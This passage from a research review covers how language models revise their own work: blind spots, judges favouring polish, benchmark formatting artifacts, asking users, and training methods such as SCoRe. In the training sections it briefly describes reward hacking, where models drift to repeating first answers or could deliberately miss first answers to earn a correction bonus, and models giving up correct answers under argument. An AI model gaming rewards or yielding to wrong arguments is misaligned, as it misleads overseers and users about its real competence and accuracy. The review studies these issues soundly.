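Training probably explains why. Texts used to train chat models rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it, whereas the reasoning that reasoning models write out contains many words like "wait" and "hmm". When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning model, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models with built-in reasoning had little or no blind spot.

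The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use, because the experimenter planted the errors in the models' responses. In a check with real errors, models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the mistakes they had made and left uncorrected when the same mistakes appeared in a user's message. The share they could have caught is at least that high and may be higher, but the result suggests that lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle with real errors than with planted ones.

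The benchmark also contains only cases with errors, so the 89.3% figure for "Wait" does not account for correct answers that the word might lead a model to abandon. Llama 3 8B abandoned correct answers when Yang, Zhang and colleagues encouraged it to look for errors.

The test also differs from a revision loop in that the model was still in the middle of its reply, so nobody had asked it to review anything. A user who writes "improve this" starts a new turn and implies that something needs attention, so even a vague request may have some of the same effect as "Wait". The blind spot probably does more to explain why errors survive in first drafts than why revisions fail to remove them.

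### Accepting a correct fix

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found no sign that four mid-sized or small models resisted corrections to their own writing, which models might do if they overrate it. The four were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B.

The models wrote texts that had to follow simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a given word. A program picked out drafts that broke a rule and, for each one, an edit that fixed the problem without breaking another rule. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another company, given only the task, the draft and the edit, also accepted or rejected the edit. Neither model was told that the edit was correct.

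The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the correct edits, and the outside models rejected 20.4%. With only 85 drafts, the true rejection rate for the writers could be anywhere from 12.9 points lower than the outside models' rate to 2.7 points higher. In 38 of the writers' 39 rejections, the reason given was a flaw in the edit, like "the name is now in the limerick, but the rhyme scheme is broken". In the other, it was a preference for the original. Some of the objections to flaws may have been fair, since the program checked the rules but not the rhymes.

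Guey and Bougault acknowledge that an unusually strict outside model could hide some self-preference in the writer. The writers' rejection rates were all close to 15%, but the outside models' rates ranged from 9% to 44%, depending on which models judged which drafts. Every edit was also correct, so a model that accepted everything would have had a perfect record. The experiment therefore tested whether models accept good corrections, but not whether they can tell them from bad ones.

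This result seems to contradict the evidence of self-bias, but the models had different things to do in the three experiments.

| Experiment | The model's task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Put a score on its own translation | The translation's true score | The model overrated its work |
| Tsui | Notice an error while continuing its own reply | The same error in a user's message | The model corrected far fewer errors in its own reply |
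| Guey and Bougault | Accept or reject one finished edit | Another model's decision on the same edit | No detectable difference |

In Guey and Bougault's experiment, someone else had already found the fault and written the correction, and rules such as "use only capitals" leave little room for taste. The model didn't have to search its draft for faults or score its quality, as it must after vague feedback. Models may therefore show no resistance to changing their own text and still be poor at identifying why it needs changing.

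Guey and Bougault didn't test the strongest models or open-ended revision, such as improving an argument. Even the newest models' open-ended work still needs plenty of correction. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch grades the results by the standard it applies to its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard. The grades don't show whether such models would accept a better version of their work from somebody else.

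### Choosing between two revisions

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a link between what a model can fix and what it can judge. They had each faulty answer revised twice, once with feedback and once without, and asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. When Gemini 3 Flash made the revisions, the judge preferred the version without feedback 37.8% of the time and the version with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. Yet the revisions made with feedback had fixed more of the planted errors.

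This preference may be right, because in most cases both revisions had fixed the error, and the one made without feedback could have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error.

| Judge's choice, percentage of cases | Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | Qwen3-8B, planted errors | Qwen3-8B, real complaints |
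|---|---|---|---|---|
| The revision that fixed the fault | 54.6 | 34.0 | 80.8 | 54.0 |
| The revision that didn't | 39.0 | 62.8 | 17.3 | 40.5 |
| Tie | 6.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 5.5 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge picked the corrected answer only slightly more than half the time when the errors were planted, and 34% of the time when the complaints came from real users. The 34% figure is less certain because it depends on an automatic decision about which revision resolved the complaint, and those decisions agreed poorly with a human annotator's. People found the revisions too hard to compare, so they didn't check the judge's choices.

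When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in its planted errors, it chose the original in 97% to 99% of cases. Two separate revisions differ in many more ways, which makes a single reversed condition or wrong name easier to miss. Part of the drop to 54.6% also comes from the choice of cases. That figure covers only the 205 answers out of 2,000 with errors that Gemini 3 Flash had missed on its own, and those errors were probably among the hardest to spot.

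In the experiment, the judge model reliably identified which revisions corrected a planted error when it was given an explanation of the fix. But when asked only which revision was better, the same model often chose the faulty one. The vagueness of that question seems to cause the same trouble for a judge as a vague request does for a reviser.

A judge is least reliable on faults it couldn't have fixed itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the smaller Qwen3-8B. Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected revision in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the error without feedback, but in only 72.2% where it had needed feedback. Qwen3-8B did worse when judging its own revisions, at 67.6%, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So when a model misses a fault in its draft, asking it to check the revision is unlikely to reveal the fault.

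### What a preference for polish does to research

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge is biased towards style. Revisions made without feedback focused more on style, and the judge often preferred them even when they left the error in place. In a further test, the researchers took revisions that had failed to fix the error and had Gemini 3 Flash revise them again, once with feedback and once without. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that version 34.2% of the time over the other, which had gone through two rounds of general polishing.

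These tests can't show whether the judge detects the error but gives more weight to polish, or misses the error and rates the polish alone. The judge does poorly on faults that similar models can't fix, which suggests that in many cases it misses the error. Telling the judge what was wrong with the draft should improve its judgments if it missed the error, but may not if it gives polish more weight than accuracy.

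A study that asks a model judge for an overall preference can make useful feedback look useless or even harmful. Liu, Zhang and Choi, for example, found that answers written from scratch scored higher than answers that took account of users' feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the evaluation, not the feedback. That is plausible, though Liu, Zhang and Choi used a different kind of judge, a model trained to score single answers.

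The same preference can exaggerate the benefit of repeated revision, since each round gives the model another chance to polish. It may partly explain why a model judge preferred the tenth version of every abstract in the experiment by Wu, Xu and colleagues.

Checklist scores, like those in RefineBench, are less prone to this problem because the judge answers one specific question at a time, but they give no credit for improvements that aren't on the list. Programs that count words or run code don't need a model judge, but their results can mislead researchers in a different way.

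### Better formatting that passes for better reasoning

Many tests of self-correction use a program that looks for a final answer in the model's text. If it can't find one, it marks the answer wrong. A revision can then raise the score just by stating the answer in a form the program can read. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated this effect from real changes of answer:

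```
change in accuracy = (wrong to right − right to wrong, both answers readable)
                     + (unreadable to right)
                     − (right to unreadable)
```

Only the first line can show better or worse reasoning. The others depend on whether the program found an answer. For example, some models ran out of space before giving one, and others copied a placeholder from the instructions.

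In the main tests, which used models with up to 12 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 9B showed the largest apparent gain. Its accuracy on 400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by 14.5 percentage points (58 questions) after revision. But about a fifth of its first answers had been unreadable, and real changes of answer accounted for only 0.8 points, a net gain of three questions. In the 12 combinations of model and task where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, formatting generally had a larger effect than changes of answer.

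An unreadable first answer may also have been wrong, so the revision could have improved both the reasoning and the format. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text of the original and revised answers but forced the model to finish each one with a readable letter or number. Qwen3.5 9B's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. Formatting seems to explain most of the gain but perhaps not all of it. The rest could be real improvement, or the forced ending may have prompted the model to work out an answer it hadn't yet reached.

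Unreadable answers can make revision look harmful as well. With an early set of instructions, revisions often ended before the answer, and revising appeared to lower Qwen3.5 2B's score on school mathematics by 21.3 points. More than half of that drop came from formatting. With better instructions, the loss was only 1.7 points. Some of the older evidence against self-correction may therefore be too pessimistic, while some of the evidence for it is too favourable. Kamoi and colleagues had already warned that weak first answers make revision look good, and graders count unreadable answers as weak. Unreadable answers might also explain the very low first scores on hard science questions in CorrectBench, though that is only a guess.

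Some revisions changed the answer itself, not just its format. The 4B and 9B models made small but real gains on trivia questions with short answers. The smallest models, 0.8B and 2B, often changed their answers, usually for the worse. In a less complete test of two much larger models, revision appeared to raise scores by up to 27.5 points, but changes to the answers themselves added nothing to the score on any task.

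A revision may help someone who reads the whole reply less than the scores suggest, because the first reply may already contain a nearly finished answer. For school mathematics problems where Qwen3.5 4B's first answer was unreadable, Chen and colleagues had the model continue its reply from the words "Therefore, my final answer is". This produced the right answer in 63.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% for the full process of review and revision. When a reply breaks off or never states a conclusion, asking for the conclusion is likely to work better than asking the model to reconsider.

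## Criteria, edit plans, questions and training

Users and developers can make revision more dependable, but each method fixes only part of the process. An edit plan can keep a model from dropping the library's opening hours when it rewrites the paragraph, but it can't tell the model that the reader wanted visitor numbers. The model might learn that by asking the reader, though asking doesn't make the edit any more careful.

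### Criteria and edit plans

The most direct remedy for vague feedback is to replace it with explicit instructions. These can state what the finished text needs, which helps the model find the fault, as RefineBench's checklists did when models could see them. They can also state what to change and what to leave alone, which helps the model edit without making the text worse.

In Mr Dre, research agents had damaged much of their own reports during revision. Chen and colleagues tested giving the agent instructions about what to change. GPT-4.1 read the question, the report and the user's feedback, and turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan. Fixed instructions at the end told the agent to carry out only those steps and not to rewrite the whole report. In a second test, Qwen3-30B-A3B revised the report instead of the agent. It is a fairly small open model that follows instructions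 well, and it could run up to ten web searches.

The table shows the results for 75 questions when the user asked for one missing piece of content. Citation accuracy, the percentage of cited claims that their sources support, started at 74.6% for OpenAI's agent and 68.7% for DR Tulu.

| Agent and remedy | Break rate | Change in coverage | Citation accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, none | 29.6 | −3.7 | 52.4 |
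| OpenAI, edit plan | 16.1 | +2.2 | 48.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7 | +5.1 | 44.2 |
| DR Tulu, none | 25.6 | +0.6 | 64.6 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14.1 | +3.4 | 70.0 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5 | +5.8 | 60.3 |

With either remedy, OpenAI's agent gained coverage instead of losing it. The agents carried out about 90% of the requests even without help, so most of the improvement came from keeping the rest of the report intact. The separate reviser did best, perhaps because developers train research agents to search and write long reports, not to make small edits.

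However, the OpenAI agent's citations were less accurate with either remedy than with neither. The remedies also helped much less with requests to change the format. The OpenAI agent's break rate fell from 19.1% to 14.5% with an edit plan and to 16.8% with the reviser, and DR Tulu's hardly changed.

Chen and colleagues tested these remedies only on feedback that already specified what was missing or how to change the layout, so GPT-4.1 had to work out where to make the change but didn't have to identify the problem. With feedback like "make this stronger", the planner would have to guess the problem and could write a precise plan for the wrong change.

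### Guidance about the research

Useful feedback doesn't have to list every missing item. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, gave agents advice on how they had done their research. After each report, GPT-4.1 looked at which hidden criteria the report had met or failed, then wrote a short message about two or three themes, such as where to dig deeper and what kind of evidence to look for, without repeating the criteria.

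The agent writing a report on detecting deepfakes received a message that the section on regulation read like a policy summary and did not draw on the laws themselves. In the next draft, the agent gave the formal identifier of the EU's AI Act, the duties in Article 50 and the date they take effect. It also added figures on how badly detectors perform outside the laboratory. The report's score rose from 50 to 79 out of 100.

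The researchers tested three models in LangChain's research agent on 50 tasks. The table gives their average scores.

| Model | First report | After unaided revision | After one guided revision | After two guided revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

One round of guidance added 8 to 15 points, while unaided revision added almost nothing. The agents did more research when revising unaided than for the first report, but they didn't know where to direct that effort.

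The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the guidance, because GPT-4.1 wrote it after seeing the results of the marking scheme. A colleague who only found the report thin could not have written it. Even with this guidance, the agents met only 35% to 40% of the criteria they had previously failed.

A second round of guidance helped DeepSeek but lowered GPT-4.1's score by five points. Sabharwal and colleagues compared the second and third reports. GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its sources and under 2% of its five-word sequences, so it had mostly written a new report, and it failed 24% of the criteria it had previously met. DeepSeek kept 54% of its sources and 27% of its five-word sequences, and failed only 9% of the criteria it had previously met. This supports the suspicion that research agents lose content because they rewrite the text from scratch instead of editing it, but three models are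 too few to prove it, and DeepSeek used far more computing power.

GPT-4.1's third reports improved mainly on tasks where the second had scored badly. The second reports averaged 45 on tasks where the third scored higher, and 66 on the rest. Chance would produce some of that difference, as with the edited abstracts. Still, fully rewriting a decent report again risks losing a lot of good material to add a few missing points.

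Guidance doesn't help when the agent can't find the evidence. One task required quarterly figures for CME Group, which runs futures exchanges. The feedback rightly told the agent to use the company's quarterly filings, but the agent reported that one key figure was unavailable, and every calculation that depended on it failed. The rewrite also replaced a correct profit figure with a wrong one. The score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

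### Asking the user

If the user knows what is missing, the model can ask. Models seldom ask unless prompted to, even when they can identify a request as unclear.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most of the models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous. But when they were simply asked the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even less common.

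The same models also classed many clear questions as ambiguous, so if they had asked for clarification whenever they judged a request unclear, they would often have bothered users for no reason. The models were also fairly old, and included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Vague feedback may be harder to spot than an ambiguous question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, whereas a request that leaves out information gives no sign of what is missing. "Shorten the sentence about opening hours" is ambiguous if two sentences mention opening hours, and a model can find both in the text. "This isn't convincing" is easy to understand, but it leaves out what would convince the reader.

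Newer research agents also tend to guess. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, took detailed research questions and removed their scope, their technical terms, their stated preferences, or all three. Three agents, one running on GPT-5.4, answered both versions. The agents asked for clarification in 0% to 18% of runs, depending on the agent and the kind of question. In most runs they showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

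Removing all three kinds of detail lowered the answers' scores by 26% to 65%, judged against the original question. One question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the answer moved towards patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. The citations in such answers were about as accurate as before, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect the agent had answered a different question. Leaving out the scope or the exact terms usually did more harm than leaving out preferences about the answer, such as its format.

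Sometimes an agent stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, those runs lost more quality than runs where the agent noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, so the result doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm.

### What asking gains and costs

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, nobody was available to answer questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed important information from office, software and tool-use tasks and let agents ask a simulated user who knew it. The table covers 100 tool-use tasks, and a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

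| Model | Full instructions | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |

(The 100% scores are partly a result of the selection, because the researchers chose tasks that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could solve with full instructions.)

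Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss for three of these models, but none of them got back to its original score. Poor questions may be part of the reason. The models often combined several questions into one, and they were much more likely to have asked too little in attempts that failed.

The benefit of asking also depended on the task. When the agents had to repair software, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and gained nothing, but it already solved 79% without asking. A chatbot given only a pasted paragraph has more reason to ask than a coding agent, which can sometimes find the missing detail in the code.

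Questions take up the user's time, and some are unnecessary. Among the GPT-5.2 attempts that included questions, a model judge found unnecessary ones in 38%. Instructions can change how many questions a model asks. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions across 300 attempts, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they said the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added about nine points, which may or may not be worth the user's extra time.

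In a related test, the researchers compared deleting a detail with replacing it with a vague phrase, such as "the file" or "an appropriate color". Agents often made a confident wrong assumption when given the vague phrase, but sometimes noticed that something was missing when the detail was deleted. A user who doesn't know what standard to set may therefore do better to say so than to ask for an "appropriate" tone.

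These gains probably overstate what asking would achieve for prose, because the simulated user had the exact detail the agent needed. A reader who finds a paragraph unconvincing may not know why, like the younger pupils in Scardamalia and Bereiter's experiment, so "What would you like me to change?" might only produce another vague answer. Offering a choice, such as "Do you want visitor figures, or should I make the claim more modest?", may help more because the reader only has to recognise the right answer. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), which deals with writing tasks, similarly uses a prompt that encourages questions that spark the user's own thoughts and discourages ones that only clarify existing details.

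### Outside checks

Models can find some faults without a person's help by using outside tools. In CRITIC, a well-known early method that Zhibin Gou and colleagues proposed in 2023, the model writes a draft and tests it with a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter. It then writes a criticism based on what the tool returned, and revises. The tool helps the model find out whether anything is wrong, which is the step models do worst on their own.

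Some tools do more of that step than others. A program that counts words or runs tests reports whether the draft passes. With a check like that after every revision, GPT-5.6 Sol met nearly every length and wording rule in the experiment by Jiang, Liu and colleagues. A search engine only returns pages, so the model still has to identify a doubtful claim, look it up and compare the results with its draft.

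Recent results suggest that access to search is not enough to make revision reliable. When Sabharwal and colleagues told agents to revise unaided, the agents searched the web more than before, but their scores barely changed. The separate reviser in Mr Dre could also search, yet OpenAI's reports lost more citation accuracy with that reviser than without it. Chen and colleagues had a model compare each cited claim with its source to score the reports, but they didn't send the failures back to the reviser. Including such a check in the revision loop would be closer to running tests on code, and it seems a more promising use of search than letting the model decide what to look up.

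For the library paragraph, an annual report could confirm the visitor numbers, but no document can show whether they will persuade the reader.

### Why training on corrections can fail

Developers can also try to train a model to revise better, most obviously by having it imitate examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this often disappoints and proposed an alternative called SCoRe.

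The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on competition mathematics. After its first attempt, the model received an instruction that began "There might be an error in the solution above". It wasn't told whether there was one, so the feedback was fully vague. The table compares several kinds of training on 500 problems. The break and fix rates are calculated from the published shares of problems that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

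| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Break rate | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 | 9.7 |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 35.4 | 12.1 |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
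| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 14.5 |

A model trained only on successful corrections still changed a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples where a right answer stays right fixed this, but mostly by making the model less likely to change anything. In one case, no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong on the second attempt. The trained models often returned their first solution unchanged.

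A second weakness of imitation is that the examples contain the original model's mistakes, while the trained model makes somewhat different ones. During training on paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives a reward for good results, solves the second problem because the model practises on its current mistakes, but it doesn't solve the first. If the reward depends on whether the second attempt is right, the model can earn it either by learning to correct errors or by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it. Both work equally well on the training problems, and Kumar and colleagues found that under ordinary reinforcement learning the model drifted towards repeating its first answer.

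### How SCoRe rewards correction

SCoRe blocks this shortcut in two stages. In the first stage, the reward depends only on the second attempt, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can't increase its reward by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to make useful changes.

In the second stage, the model earns rewards for both attempts, and the second attempt also carries a bonus for progress. If *r1* and *r2* are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

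```
reward for the second attempt = r2 + α × (r2 − r1)
```

The constant α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, for instance, correcting a wrong answer scores 3, keeping a right answer scores 1, leaving a wrong answer wrong scores 0, and making a right answer wrong scores −2. The formula therefore penalizes newly introduced errors, which a high fix rate can hide.

When α is greater than 1, a wrong first answer followed by a right one earns more in total than two right answers, so a model might learn to get the first answer wrong on purpose. There's no sign that this happened, because first attempts were equally accurate with and without the bonus.

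One of the corrected problems asks for the remainder when a product is divided by 7. The model reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. The instruction didn't mention arithmetic, but on the second attempt the model replaced the 8 with 1, its remainder when divided by 7, before multiplying. This gave 24 and the right answer, 3.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points. The original model lost 11.2 points when it revised, while the SCoRe-trained model gained 4.4, so most of the improvement comes from no longer making answers worse. Both stages of training contributed, since the gain from revising fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. For computer programming, the researchers trained an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second.

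A stricter comparison is with a model trained only for its first attempt, which scored 61.8%, 2.6 points below SCoRe after revision. SCoRe also gained more accuracy from writing 16 solutions and revising each once (10.5 points) than from taking the most common answer from 32 solutions (7.4 points). Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so later rounds may work less well.

### Training after SCoRe

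Later researchers have mostly kept to reinforcement learning. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes two such methods. S2R trains checking and correcting separately, and ReVISE teaches a model to verify its own answers. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model in two stages to write code that reproduces a chart. The first stage uses many different revisions of the same draft, and the second trains drafts and revisions together.

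In a later comparison on mathematics problems, reported in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), SCoRe scored lower on average than Reflexion, partly because its rewritten solutions often hit the length limit.

A more serious limit is that models often give up correct answers when somebody argues with them. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, put 327 questions to models and then confronted each answer with answers and arguments from 17 challengers, most of them other models. Qwen3-8B kept its answer in only 53% of the cases where it was right and the challenger was wrong, but it accepted 84% of good corrections. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 25% and 93%. Training with SCoRe, which teaches models to respond to "there might be an error", improved the first answers but hardly changed how often the models gave up correct ones, so it evidently doesn't teach them to resist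 bad arguments.

Abbasloo and Cheng therefore trained the models to challenge their own answers. The model answers a question, writes the strongest argument it can against its answer, judges whether that argument is valid, and answers again. It writes the argument without seeing the correct answer, so it challenges right and wrong answers alike. The reward penalizes abandoning a right answer and rejecting a valid correction equally. Compared with ordinary training, this method reduced the share of correct answers that the models abandoned against eleven of the strongest challengers by 25 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36 for Gemma 2 9B, with no loss of accuracy on first answers. The method improves the decision about whether to change an answer, but the challengers supplied full arguments rather than bare complaints like "this is wrong".

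All these rewards require a known right answer or a checkable result, and most prose has neither. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by using a model as the judge. They had noticed that reasoning helped very little with writing. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest from 20.9 to 67.3, but its score on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, only from 71.2 to 71.8. When models reasoned about writing, they mostly planned and rarely checked or revised their work.

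To teach models to criticise and revise their own text, the researchers had one model write a text and another criticise it against a list of criteria. The writer then restated the criticism as its own thought, with phrases like "Wait, I found that...", and revised the text. Only revisions that raised the judge's score went into the training examples. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward each reflection that found a real problem, proposed a suitable change and led to that change in the final text. They penalised reflections that failed on any of these points, which discouraged the model from inventing faults.

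Training raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 71.8 to 83.8, close to GPT-5's 85.9. Reinforcement learning without the examples of reflection and revision reached 78.4, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on those examples. The training also rewarded texts that a model judge preferred, and such judges can give polish more weight than substance.

Even so, this is the closest any of these methods comes to revising prose. The model revises before anyone sees the text, and the tests did not include a user asking for something better. SCoRe's tests included a vague request to revise, but only for mathematics and code.
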